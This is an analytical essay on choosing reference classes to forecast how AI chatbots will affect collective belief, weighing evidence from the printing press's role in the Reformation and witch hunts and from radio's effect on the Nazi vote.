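# Choosing reference classes for forecasting AI's effects on collective epistemics

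## Reference classes, base rates and what is being forecast

In reference class forecasting, a forecaster picks a set of past cases similar to the new one (the reference class), finds out how often or how strongly some outcome occurred in them (the base rate), and expects the new case to turn out much as they did. Planners use the method to estimate what a railway will cost. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use a looser form of it to predict how chatbots will affect collective epistemics, meaning how well a population forms, shares and corrects its beliefs. Chatbots here are conversational products built on large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. These writers take their past cases from earlier media, chiefly the printing press, radio, television and social media.

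The writers cited here disagree less about history than about which past medium AI resembles, and their choice of medium tends to determine their forecast. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* compares generative AI to Gutenberg's press, which brought pamphlet wars and forged indulgences, and predicts that deepfakes and misinformation will play the same part now. The historian Yuval Noah Harari draws a similar warning from the period. According to *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Philosophy Now's review of his book, he blames print for flooding Europe with tales of a satanic conspiracy, which fed the witch hunts. The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, starts from American network television and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He calls a medium converging if its spread makes people's pictures of reality more alike, and diverging if it makes them less alike. On his account,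 print and social media were diverging and the three television networks were converging, and chatbots belong with the networks because they answer everyone in much the same way. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* also contrasts AI with the printing press, and suggests that a handful of AI systems may be restoring a shared reality. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* instead predicts a society with "no shared understanding of the world".

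### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used to explain the method with a story about one of his own mistakes, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*. Kahneman's team was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40 percent had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had not used this knowledge in his own guess. The team carried on for eight more years and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

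The first guesses came from the inside view, in which people thought about their own project's plan and staff and imagined how the work would go. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which ignores those details and treats the project as one more member of a class. Flyvbjerg sets out three steps for taking the outside view deliberately.

1. Choose a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the cases to be comparable.
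2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new case in the distribution.

Rail projects, for example, cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average in the data Flyvbjerg reports. A planner whose engineers estimate a line at $1 billion would therefore start from about $1.45 billion, look at how widely past overruns varied, and depart from the average only with a good reason. In statistical terms, the planner moves the estimate towards the mean of the class and widens the range of uncertainty towards the range seen in the class.

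The history of media provides poor material for each step. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam, puts the usual minimum at 20 to 30 past projects, but writers compare AI with only four or five earlier media. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) concedes that even for infrastructure, identifying the right class "involves both art and science". Flyvbjerg grants that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent. He also grants that the right class is harder to choose when forecasting a new and unfamiliar technology, and chatbots fit that description.

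### Choosing the class

The difficulty in the first step dates back to at least the 1860s, when the logician John Venn noticed that any one thing belongs to indefinitely many classes, and that the frequency of an outcome differs from class to class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the problem its modern form and recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. His advice helps only when the candidate classes nest inside one another.

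Reference classes often overlap without one containing the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle about a rodeo where 99 percent of the crowd got in without paying. Among the former Boy Scouts there, only 10 percent didn't pay, and among the Canadians, a third didn't. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout present. The three classes give different probabilities that he paid, and the class that fits him best has no other members from which to estimate one. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that some version of this problem arises for every account of probability informative enough to guide a decision, not only for those that define probability as frequency.

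Like Alfred, a chatbot belongs to several reference classes. It can be grouped with network television because a few companies control it, with the printing press because it makes text cheap to produce, and with social media because it can adjust to each user. No earlier medium fits all three descriptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) considers another class, past alarms about writing, print, the telephone and the internet, and judges most of them to have been excessive. That base rate suggests that forecasters should discount today's alarm. The paper treats it as informative but not decisive, because AI agents can replace a step of reasoning, while the earlier tools only stored or carried its results. The base rate is also for a different outcome. The past alarms were mostly about loss of memory and skill, and a medium can set people against each other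 without harming their memories.

Roth and Tolbert offer a way around the reference class problem for forecasters who make many predictions at once. If two statistical models of hospital readmission disagree about thousands of patients, those patients form a reference class, and their outcomes will show that at least one model is wrong. A single forecast, such as one about AI's effect on public belief, can't be checked this way, at least until someone breaks it into many smaller ones about particular countries, groups and outcomes.

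Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, uses the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side picks the reference class that yields its preferred answer. He accepts that the outside view predicts very well how long someone's Christmas shopping will take. He argues that this works because the forecaster has a dozen earlier Christmases to draw on, and the coming one differs from them no more than they differ from each other. When a new case differs more from the past examples than they differ from one another, he would call the exercise an analogy. He also argues that when a hundred reference classes are available for a question twenty years out, choosing one assumes the conclusion.

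A chatbot may well pass his test for membership in the class of media, because printing, radio, television and social media already differ so much from one another. But that variety also leaves the class without a useful base rate, since its members are supposed to have had opposite effects. Narrowing the class to network television gives a clear base rate, but it is based on only one case.

Others in the debate answered Yudkowsky by citing long-range questions on which the outside view would have been right. Predictions that some resource would run out and end economic growth had persuasive details behind them, but growth continued at its usual rate. Yudkowsky replied with nuclear weapons, powered flight and the internet, which a forecaster relying on precedent would have dismissed. Neither list proves much, because both sides chose their examples knowing how things had turned out. A better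 reply to Yudkowsky is that his distinction is one of degree, because even treating next Christmas as the same kind of event as the last ten is a judgement, though an easy one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wants people to stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using instead. He found the phrase applied to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, gut feeling and suspicion of anything that sounds strange, all of which borrowed credibility from experiments on reference classes proper. One of his suggested replacements is "analogy", for comparisons with few cases and looser similarities. One critic thought it enough to say "an outside view" rather than "the outside view", which at least acknowledges that there are others. By Kokotajlo's standard, nearly all comparisons between AI and earlier media are analogies.

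When an interviewer asked Kahneman in 2023 how to choose a reference class, he deferred to Flyvbjerg as the expert. In an excerpt on the blog Conversable Economist, he supposed that Flyvbjerg would recommend picking more than one class and looking at the statistics for all of them: "if they are discrepant, you need to do some more thinking". Print and television are discrepant, so by this rule a forecaster of AI's effects needs to think further, but the rule doesn't include a method for doing so.

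In *AI is (not) the new*, Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) object to "gestalt analogies", which compare whole technologies without specifying the relevant shared property. The printing press might stand for the scale of distribution, the upsetting of established authorities or the speed of change, and each implies a different lesson. They also distinguish structural consequences, which follow from the mechanism, from contingent ones, which depend on circumstances. Thousands of identical copies were a structural consequence of print, while the split in the Catholic Church was contingent because it needed vernacular translations and the protection of local princes. A forecaster who expects AI to divide people because print did therefore has to show that the relevant circumstances, as well as the mechanism, are similar. This scheme makes an analogy explicit enough to argue with, but it doesn't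 identify which shared property predicts the outcome, and Qadri and colleagues admit that people can disagree about which consequences are structural.

### Five outcomes that forecasts run together

Some of the disagreement would disappear if forecasters specified which outcome they were forecasting. Accuracy is how close people's beliefs are to the truth. Diversity is how much those beliefs vary across the population. Issue polarization is the distance between groups' positions on a policy or a question of fact, so if people sort themselves into camps, it can grow while the overall spread of opinion stays the same. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust between political groups, whatever their positions. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that affective polarization only makes sense as a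 comparison between feelings towards one's own side and feelings towards the other. Trust concerns which sources and institutions people rely on, and more trust is good only if the source deserves it.

These can change independently. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass that would eliminate 100 jobs at local shops. Half the townspeople read one newspaper and believe the figure is 80, while the other half read another and believe it is 120. Then a radio station replaces both papers and tells everyone the figure is 120.

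| | Two newspapers | One station |
|---|---|---|
| What people believe | half say 80, half say 120 | everyone says 120 |
| Average error per person | 20 | 20 |
| Gap between the two halves | 40 | 0 |
| Error of the town's average belief | 0 | 20 |

Diversity of belief has vanished, and so has issue polarization if the two halves were rival parties. The average person is exactly as wrong as before, but the town's collective estimate is worse because individual errors no longer cancel out. In general, the average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of their average belief plus the variance of their beliefs. In the town, that sum is 0 + 400 before the station and 400 + 0 after it. A medium that reduces variance improves individual accuracy only if the squared error of the average rises by less than the variance falls. The table doesn't show whether affective polarization has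 changed, meaning whether the two halves like each other any better.

Matthews has the same reservation about his favourite case, the networks. He writes that they gave Americans a shared picture of the world, but that it was an "inherently limited and slanted consensus". Likewise, if print did persuade large numbers of Europeans of one satanic plot, as in Harari's example of the witch hunts, it made their beliefs more alike but less accurate. Someone who cites the witch hunts is forecasting something different from someone who cites the Reformation, even though both are using the printing press as a precedent.

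### The persuasion rate

To compare media at all, the second step of the method needs outcomes in a common unit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field studies, use the persuasion rate: the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moves to the intended behaviour. They compute it as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y_0)

Here T is the treated group, C is the control group, y is the share of each group that shows the behaviour, e is the share that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would have shown the behaviour with no message.

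Suppose a partisan channel reaches some towns and not others by an accident of geography. This is a natural experiment, in which accidental variation in exposure replaces random assignment. The channel's party does 2 points better in the towns that get the signal, and the share of people who watch is 40 points higher there. Dividing 0.02 by 0.40 gives 0.05, so the party gains five votes for every 100 extra viewers. But half the population would have voted for the party anyway (y_0 = 0.5), which leaves 50 of those 100 viewers to win over. The persuasion rate is therefore five out of 50, or 10 percent.

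Without this correction, raw effects mislead. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the treated group received it, and 80 percent of people vote regardless, the persuasion rate is 50 percent. In the studies they survey, the raw effect of partisan news on vote share ranged from 0.4 points for the arrival of Fox News on local cable to 11.2 points for free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*. The corresponding persuasion rates are 11.6 and 20 percent, which are proportionally much closer.

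Television's persuasion rate varies. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) puts an upper bound of about 3 percent on the rate for watching televised election debates. A channel's content and how one-sided it is seem to matter at least as much as the technology.

The formula also has a technical weakness. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) aims to measure the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts with it. It shows that f does not in general equal this probability for any population, because the first fraction describes people who watch because the channel became available, while the second describes everybody. If only people who would otherwise have rejected the party start watching, and the channel converts them all, the first fraction is 1, and with y_0 at 0.5 the formula gives 200 percent. The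 paper's published version concludes that the usual measure often overstates the true rate. Published figures are therefore better for rough comparison than for exact prediction.

For forecasts about chatbots, a larger limitation is that a persuasion rate presupposes a direction of persuasion. Two rival channels, each with a rate of 10 percent among its own audience, can polarize a country, while a single channel with the same rate brings people's views closer together. Jun and Lee also have to assume that a message never backfires in order to recover the true rate. If a message persuades some people and repels others, its net effect can be zero even as their views move further apart. A forecaster of polarization therefore also needs to know who is persuading whom, and in which direction.

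### From one user to a whole society

A forecaster also cannot take the effect on one person over a few weeks and multiply it by the population, because people influence each other. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook in which users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The direct effect was 60,000 extra votes, and effects on the users' friends added another 280,000. The total was more than five times what a study of isolated individuals would have found. Other reactions can dampen the initial effect or even reverse it, so no fixed multiplier converts the individual effect into the social one.

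Effects that build up over years may not reverse within weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that if long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would lose hardly any fluency, but nobody would conclude that the app had taught them nothing. Experiments that pay people to leave a social network for a month can lead to that mistake if a small change after leaving is taken to mean that the network had little effect.

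Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, makes a related case about teenagers' mental health. Critics claim that social media harms teenagers when their whole age group uses it for years, but most trials measure what happens when individuals quit for a few weeks while everyone else stays. These trials could find a small effect even if mass adoption had a large one, because a teenager who quits still lives among people who haven't. Felton recommends randomizing whole groups instead of individuals, and names widespread access to generative AI as a subject for such trials. Natural experiments that compare towns or districts capture effects that spread between neighbours, but they miss anything that changes the whole country, such as a party rewriting its platform to suit the new medium.

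Trials that compare individuals may miss chatbots' effects on the supply of news. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026) models what happens when readers can get an AI summary instead of the underlying articles. The model is theoretical and uses no data on real publishers. In it, publishers keep their political positions but change the kind of information they provide, and content polarizes. When the AI tailors its summaries to each reader, publishers have a further reason to provide less information of broad value, because the AI would use it to compete with them. Polarization can then increase before any reader has switched to the AI. A trial comparing chatbot users with non-users at that point would find no difference, because both groups would be reading the same altered news.

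## How the printing press changed belief in Europe

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450, and his Bible was on sale by 1455. Writers who expect AI to divide people often cite the pamphlet wars, the split in the Catholic Church and the witch hunts that followed. Economists and sociologists have tested parts of this story by comparing cities. They find that print mattered, but that its effect varied with the decade, the region and the local book trade. Printers also gave Europeans shared maps, law codes and dictionaries.

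### More books at lower prices

Elizabeth Eisenstein (1968), in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, estimated that a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little under a year. An early printed edition had between 200 and 1,000 copies. Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated book output across thirteen centuries. According to their figure for 1550, quoted by Our World in Data, Western Europe produced about 3 million books that year, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century.

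Book output was already growing before Gutenberg, as universities and towns bought more manuscripts. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* uses the same estimates to calculate that output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. The manuscript figures depend on many successive corrections to a sample of surviving copies, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

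In a summary of their research for the LSE, the economists Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold estimate that book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for over a century, or 1.7 percent after allowing for differences in content and format. Over 100 years, those rates compound to falls of about 91 and 82 percent. AI Impacts cites a similar estimate for the Netherlands, of a roughly fivefold drop between 1460 and 1550.

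### Reading books side by side

Eisenstein thought historians had paid too much attention to how widely one text spread and too little to how many texts reached one reader. A scholar with a single manuscript tended to spend years writing commentary on it, but with a shelf of printed books, the same scholar could compare authorities without travelling and see where they disagreed. For example, printers reissued both Ptolemy's ancient maps and medieval maps of the world, and the resulting confusion encouraged people to sort out the differences. Some publishers put texts side by side for their readers. The University of Oregon lecture notes *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?* describe the London Polyglot Bible of 1657, which printed nine versions of the text in parallel.

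Many of these contradictions were older than print. According to Lane Community College's *Elizabeth Eisenstein Features of Print Culture* (2017), writers of the time noticed much more conflict in printed works than in medieval commentary. Eisenstein argued that the tradition had looked unified to earlier readers because they had seen so few books. A forecaster who measures visible disagreement before and after a new medium arrives will therefore count some old disagreements as new.

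Printing also changed how people corrected mistakes. A publisher who found an error could issue one list of errata to readers everywhere, which no scribe could do because every handwritten copy had its own errors. But printing could also repeat a mistake across many copies. In 1631, the printers of the "Wicked Bible" left the word "not" out of the seventh commandment and had to pay a fine.

Having more texts to compare didn't reliably bring readers closer to the truth. Eisenstein warned that print brought "new forms of mystification" along with new forms of enlightenment. Before 1500, printers issued fifteen editions of writings credited to Hermes Trismegistus, which scholars took for remains of pure ancient Egyptian wisdom. Isaac Casaubon didn't show until the early seventeenth century that the collection dated from the third century AD. Print probably widened some people's reading but narrowed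 that of other buyers, who made no comparisons because Bibles, catechisms and religious tracts filled their shelves.

Eisenstein called these ideas conjectures, and they are hard to test because few readers recorded what they noticed. Economists have instead been able to measure which church cities joined, because those choices were recorded.

### Did a press make a city Protestant?

In 1517 the theologian Martin Luther attacked abuses in the Catholic Church, including indulgences, which the Church sold as remission of punishment for sin. By 1520 his 30 publications had sold over 300,000 copies. Reformers' pamphlets were usually about eight pages long, and people read them aloud in inns and marketplaces because in most towns perhaps one person in ten or fewer could read. Earlier critics with similar complaints, such as John Wycliffe and Jan Hus, had no printing press, and the Church suppressed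 their movements. But in the sixteenth century the Ottoman threat also pushed the pope and the emperor into concessions, so comparing Luther with Wycliffe and Hus doesn't isolate the effect of print.

The economist Jared Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. A draft of the article, Rubin (2012), shows how heavily that figure depends on the statistical methods used. In the raw data, cities with a press were, if anything, less likely to turn Protestant. Presses went to large towns and bishops' seats, where the Church was strong and was one of the printers' biggest customers. After adjusting for size, bishops, universities, trade links and geography, Rubin found that a press raised a city's chance of being Protestant by 9.4 points in 1560 and 11 points in 1600. He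 detected no effect with this method for 1530, when Luther's pamphlets should have mattered most.

Rubin suspected that differences in literacy obscured the press's true effect. Literate towns attracted printers, but many of their literate people were clergy with reasons to resist Luther, and no one had recorded literacy before the press. He therefore used a city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects the city's chance of having a press but is otherwise unconnected with its religion. Gutenberg's associates kept the method of casting metal type to themselves, so printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles.

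Suppose cities near Mainz were 20 points more likely to have a press than otherwise similar cities far away, and 8 points more likely to turn Protestant. If distance affected religion only through the press, the extra presses must account for all 8 points. Dividing 8 by 20 gives an effect of 40 points for a city that gained a press. The first fraction in the persuasion rate is calculated the same way. Rubin applied the same logic with a two-stage statistical model, and his estimates rose to 52.1 points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600.

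The method fails if being near Mainz affected religion other than through the press. Mainz was the seat of an archbishop who helped elect the emperor, and it was about 250 miles from Luther's Wittenberg. Rubin adjusted for distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the other early centre of reform. He also checked that distance from Mainz did not predict which cities had bishops, self-government, access to water or faster growth. Dittmar, however, using a different sample, found a link between distance from Mainz and city growth in the sixteenth century. Such checks also cannot cover traits that nobody recorded, such as literacy before the press.

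Being near Mainz could also have made a city more Protestant through presses in neighbouring towns. A city near Mainz without a press often had one close by, and pamphlets could travel a few miles. The calculation would then wrongly attribute the whole effect to local presses. Rubin tested this by counting any press within 10 or 20 miles. The results were broadly similar, but distance from Mainz predicted this kind of exposure less well. Using distance as an instrument also raised the 1600 estimate from 11 points to nearly 29. Rubin attributes the gap to the Church's hold on printing towns, but an imperfect instrument could also produce it.

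### Why there is no single base rate

Before publication, Rubin's headline number rose from 19 points in the January 2011 draft to 57.4 in the June 2011 draft.

| Draft | Area | Exposure by 1500 | Protestant by | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | press in the city | 1560 | 19 |
| June 2011 | Holy Roman Empire | press within 10 miles | 1600 | 57.4 |
| May 2012 | Central and Western Europe | press in the city | 1530 | 52.1 |
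| May 2012 | Central and Western Europe | press in the city | 1560 | 43.6 |
| May 2012 | Central and Western Europe | press in the city | 1600 | 28.7 |

Most of these figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The decline from 52.1 to 28.7 reflects a change over time. Cities with early presses turned Protestant sooner, but then other cities acquired presses, princes imposed their own choice of religion and the Catholic Church fought back.

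Other differences are harder to explain away. The estimated effect for 1560 of having a press in the city is more than twice as large in the May 2012 draft as in the January 2011 draft. The drafts cover different areas and use different statistical models. In a footnote to the 2012 draft, Rubin reports that a model of the earlier kind turns the 1600 estimate slightly negative, though not significantly so. A writer could cite Rubin for an effect of 57 points or 19, depending on whether they wanted to show that print transformed religion or to play it down.

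The estimates also leave out much of Europe. Every city in Italy, Spain and Portugal stayed Catholic and every city in England and Scandinavia turned Protestant, so there is no variation within these countries to explain. Rubin's results therefore describe places where some cities could turn Protestant while others stayed Catholic, above all the fragmented Holy Roman Empire. Venice is among the cities left out, even though its 268 printers produced some two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, by figures Eisenstein cites.

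A forecaster who wants a base rate from this work has to choose the population, the time horizon and the definition of exposure before looking at the results. Even then, the sensible answer is a wide range, from close to zero to more than 50 percentage points. Rubin counts cities rather than believers, so the forecaster also has to work out what the results imply about individual beliefs. Preachers or a city council often decided the religion of a whole city, so a conversion could make people within that city more alike while making them less like people in the next one. Writers who disagree about whether print made beliefs diverge may partly be looking at different scales.

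### Competition among printers

Rubin's data record whether a city had a press, but not how many firms printed there. Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* found that the number of competitors predicted what a city's printers published. An early version, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), used data on more than 295,000 publications from over 200 cities and classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic based on the wording of the texts. Close to 40 percent of printing cities had only one firm, and where there were several, they often colluded. Books were heavy and easily damaged in transport, so local firms faced only limited competition from other cities.

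A city open to new ideas might attract both more printers and more Protestants, so a correlation between the two wouldn't show that printing spread Protestantism. Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers as a natural experiment. When a master printer died, collusion among printers tended to break down and new firms moved in. Deaths shortly before 1517 therefore left some cities with more competition when Luther's ideas arrived, for reasons that had nothing to do with religion. Those cities went on to print more religious works, with the largest increase in Protestant ones. Cities that printed more Protestant works were more likely to pass Reformation laws, which expanded schooling and welfare.

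The LSE summary suggests that competition encouraged printers to sell Protestant pamphlets. Each additional firm cut book prices in its city by about 25 percent, so printers looked for ways to make their products different, and the pamphlets were something new.

If Dittmar and Seabold are right, "the printing press" is too broad a reference class, because a city with one printer and a city with five got different results from the same machine. This gives some support to grouping media by the number of independent suppliers, as people do when they compare chatbots with network television. But a sixteenth-century reader depended largely on local printers, while someone who dislikes one chatbot can open another within seconds, so it isn't obvious what would correspond to a city with a single press.

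### Witch-hunting manuals

The Reformation divided Europe between two churches, but the witch hunts spread the same false belief through both. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was far older, but in the fifteenth century some theologians developed a new theory that witches formed an organized conspiracy with the devil. The inquisitor Heinrich Kramer turned this theory into a practical handbook, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, published in Speyer in 1487. The book explained to magistrates how to investigate, interrogate and convict, and by 1650 printers had issued 28 editions in nine cities.

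Sociologists have compared the dates of these editions with the dates of the first witch trials in 553 Central European cities, using records from 1400 to 1679. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. When the number of editions in the previous ten years rose from its average of about one to nearly three, the odds that a city would hold its first trial rose by about 30 percent. Trials in nearby cities and strong links to important trading cities also raised the odds. The researchers conclude that the book supplied the theory and that neighbours' trials persuaded hesitant officials to act on it.

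The evidence about neighbours is stronger than the evidence about the book. In any given year the count of recent editions was the same for all 553 cities, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed across the region at the same time. Cities closer to the places that printed the manual were no more likely to start trials. The researchers reply that a book carries the same information however far it travels. They also considered whether printers were responding to demand from witch-hunters. Only five of the nine cities that printed the manual held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489, which counts against demand from local courts but not against demand from elsewhere.

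Local government mattered too. Member cities of the Hanseatic League, a northern trading alliance run largely by merchants, had 82 percent lower odds of starting witch trials than other cities. A forecaster who uses the witch hunts as a precedent for AI misinformation should therefore consider both how easily a false belief could spread and which officials would act on it.

### Standards, states and censors

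The same printers who sold pamphlets and witch-hunting manuals also produced reference works. Eisenstein lists calendars, dictionaries, maps, charts and increasingly regular grammatical, musical and mathematical notation. Readers in different places could now consult the same diagram or look up the same spelling. Governments printed their statutes, as England did with the *Great Boke of Statutes* in the early 1530s. Printed forms and notices also expanded official paperwork. Eisenstein writes in her 1979 book, as quoted by A Working Library, that mapping, chronology, the codification of law and the compiling of bibliographies had all been revolutionized before the end of the sixteenth century.

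Standardizing a language could unite the people who read it while separating them from readers of other languages. Nearly all the earliest printed books were in Latin, which educated people read across Europe. By the late 1500s, both popular and scholarly books were appearing in local languages. Printed dictionaries and grammars helped make each language more uniform, while scholars in different countries had less reading in common. Some printers worked against the religious divide. A review of Eisenstein's book in The New York Review of Books credits scholar-printers, among them the Estiennes and Plantin, with promoting ideals of tolerance and international brotherhood.

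Rulers tried to impose unity more directly, though at first they left printing largely alone. The papacy helped bring it to Italy in the 1460s, and Emperor Maximilian used it to win support for his policies. Authorities became warier after Luther. A papal bull of 1520 called for the burning of his books, and in 1521 the imperial assembly at Worms banned them throughout the Empire. Neither measure stopped the books from spreading, partly because works spread by reprinting and the Empire had many presses under many rulers. Privileges and monopolies gave governments another hold over printers, since a firm that depended on an official licence had reason not to offend whoever granted it.

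The historian Adrian Johns disputes the idea that print was inherently reliable. *The Printing Press as Metaphor* (Graham, 2016) describes his view that early print was messy and unstable, and that literary and scientific communities had to struggle to produce texts people could trust. Eisenstein's own evidence partly supports him. She describes early editions full of variants and errata, and printers who compiled, edited and indexed reference works themselves. But scribes could not have issued a uniform correction, however well organized they were. Print therefore seems to have made reliable texts possible, though people still had to make them reliable.

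An optimist who expects AI to improve public knowledge because print eventually did is relying on editors, scholarly societies and publishers as well as on the press itself. In Qadri and colleagues' terms, trustworthy copies were a contingent consequence of print. Graham adds that the printing press is a popular analogy for new media partly because the analogy sells books. The analogy suggests that technology advances in great leaps by its own logic, an idea few media historians now accept.

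### How long the effects took

| Change | Date | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| Presses in 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities | 1500 | 50 |
| Luther's first pamphlets | 1517–1520 | about 70 |
| Rubin's estimate of 52.1 points | 1530 | 80 |
| Maps, law codes and chronologies remade | by 1600 | up to 150 |
| Casaubon's dating of the Hermetic writings | early 1600s | over 150 |
| Mass witch trials in Würzburg and Bamberg | 1625–1632 | about 180 |

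Forecasts about AI and public belief usually concern the next election or the next decade or two. The same period after the invention of printing offers little precedent for them. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, is now four years old. Four years after Gutenberg's Bible went on sale, a printer in Strasbourg was producing one of the first Bibles printed outside Mainz. James Dewar's 1998 forecast of the internet, which also used print as its model, had the same problem.

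Part of the delay came from the slow spread of presses, and it need not recur with software that runs on phones people already own. The more useful interval may be the one that began when a divisive message arrived and presses were already common. Rubin's 52.1-point estimate is for a date only thirteen years after Luther's theses. The witch-hunting manuals took longer to have an effect. The sociologists found no immediate relationship between new editions and trials, and suggest that people needed time to read the book and pass its ideas on. Corrections could take even longer, and Casaubon's took more than a century.

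The choice of time horizon can also reverse a forecast. An observer in 1500 had fifty years of evidence about printing. Most printed books were religious and in Latin, the Church was among the trade's biggest customers, and printers produced its indulgences in bulk. That observer could reasonably have predicted that print would strengthen the Church's authority.

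## How radio changed political belief under different controllers

Printing spread under so many rulers and firms that its effects are hard to separate from theirs. This is easier to do for radio. In Germany, the same network carried news slanted against the Nazis until January 1933 and Nazi propaganda afterwards, and economists have estimated how each affected the vote. Studies of Croatia, Rwanda and the United States have used similar methods. Together, these studies suggest that radio could move people towards extremists or away from them, depending on who controlled the content and what listeners already believed.

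### German radio before and after Hitler took office

The German postal service and private investors set up nine regional broadcasting companies in 1923 and 1924. Listeners paid two marks a month, about the price of a newspaper subscription, and heard mostly concerts, plays, lectures and weather reports. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and no party campaigned on the air in the 1928 election. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against war reparations, and the government used radio to oppose it. From then on the news favoured the government, and the Nazis got almost no airtime. In the campaign for the July 1932 election, government representatives spoke on the radio 16 times and Nazis three times.

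Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and gained control of the radio stations. Over the next five weeks, before the last election in which other parties could compete, he spoke on air 16 times. Nazi officials as a group made 28 appearances, compared with four in the previous ten years.

Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. They calculated the radio signal's strength in each of more than 900 districts from the position and power of the transmitters and the terrain in between. They then used subscription records to estimate how many households would subscribe given a signal of that strength.

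Engineers placed transmitters where they would reach the most people, so districts near big cities had better reception. Because those districts might have voted differently even without radio, Adena and colleagues adjusted for population, distance to the nearest large city, occupations, religion, unemployment and votes cast in 1924, before most Germans could listen.

The change of content is a stronger check than these adjustments. A hidden trait that made districts with good reception resist the Nazis should have lowered the Nazi vote there in every election. Instead, Adena and colleagues found no relationship between reception and the Nazi vote in 1928, a negative one in 1930 and a positive one in 1933. The sign still flipped when they used a single year's signal map for both the 1930 and 1933 elections. A hidden trait could explain this only if its effect had reversed at the same time,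 for instance because these districts reacted differently to the arrests and street violence of early 1933.

| Election | Political content on radio | Nazi vote | Estimated Nazi vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | none | 2.6% | no detectable difference |
| September 1930 | pro-government | 18.2% | 22.3% |
| March 1933 | pro-Nazi | 43.9% | 41.0% |

In 1930, the Nazi gain was 0.217 points smaller for each additional percentage point of households predicted to subscribe. Multiplying that by the average district's predicted subscription rate, 18.76 percent, gives the 4.1 points in the last column. For 1933, the figures are 0.128 and 22.83, which give 2.9 points, or about a quarter of the Nazi gain since November.

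This method extends the trend to districts with no radio, although every district had some listeners. It also assumes that the parties would have campaigned the same way without radio. In an earlier draft, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2013) used a different counterfactual and estimated the effect in March 1933 at only 1.2 points. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

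Adena and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates of 36.8 percent for the 1930 message and 9.8 percent for the 1933 message. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each subscribed set. Because the calculation divides by the number of listeners, assuming two per set would roughly double both rates.

The gap between the rates doesn't show that the Weimar government had better propagandists. In 1930 it urged listeners to reject the extremists, which they could do by staying at home. In 1933 only a vote for the Nazis counted as success. The Nazi campaign was also shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

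### Party members and denunciations

Votes no longer measured opinion once the Nazis had banned the other parties, so Adena and colleagues used other records, including Nazi Party membership. Radio reception had no detectable relationship with the number of people joining the party in 1932, but between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was better. The researchers attribute 58 percent of these new members to radio, though this estimate also depends on a hypothetical Germany without radio.

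For the later 1930s, they looked at deportations of Jews before 1942, when local hostility still influenced who was deported. Most Gestapo cases against Jews began with a denunciation by non-Jewish locals. They also counted antisemitic letters from the public to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. Signal strength made no detectable difference to attacks on synagogues in November 1938, perhaps because the party organized those itself.

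These averages combine opposite effects in different cities. During the Black Death of 1348–1350, people in some German cities massacred their Jewish neighbours, while other cities with Jewish communities had no massacre. Earlier research had used these pogroms as a sign of lasting local antisemitism. In cities with a pogrom, the estimated effect of Nazi radio was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities with a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

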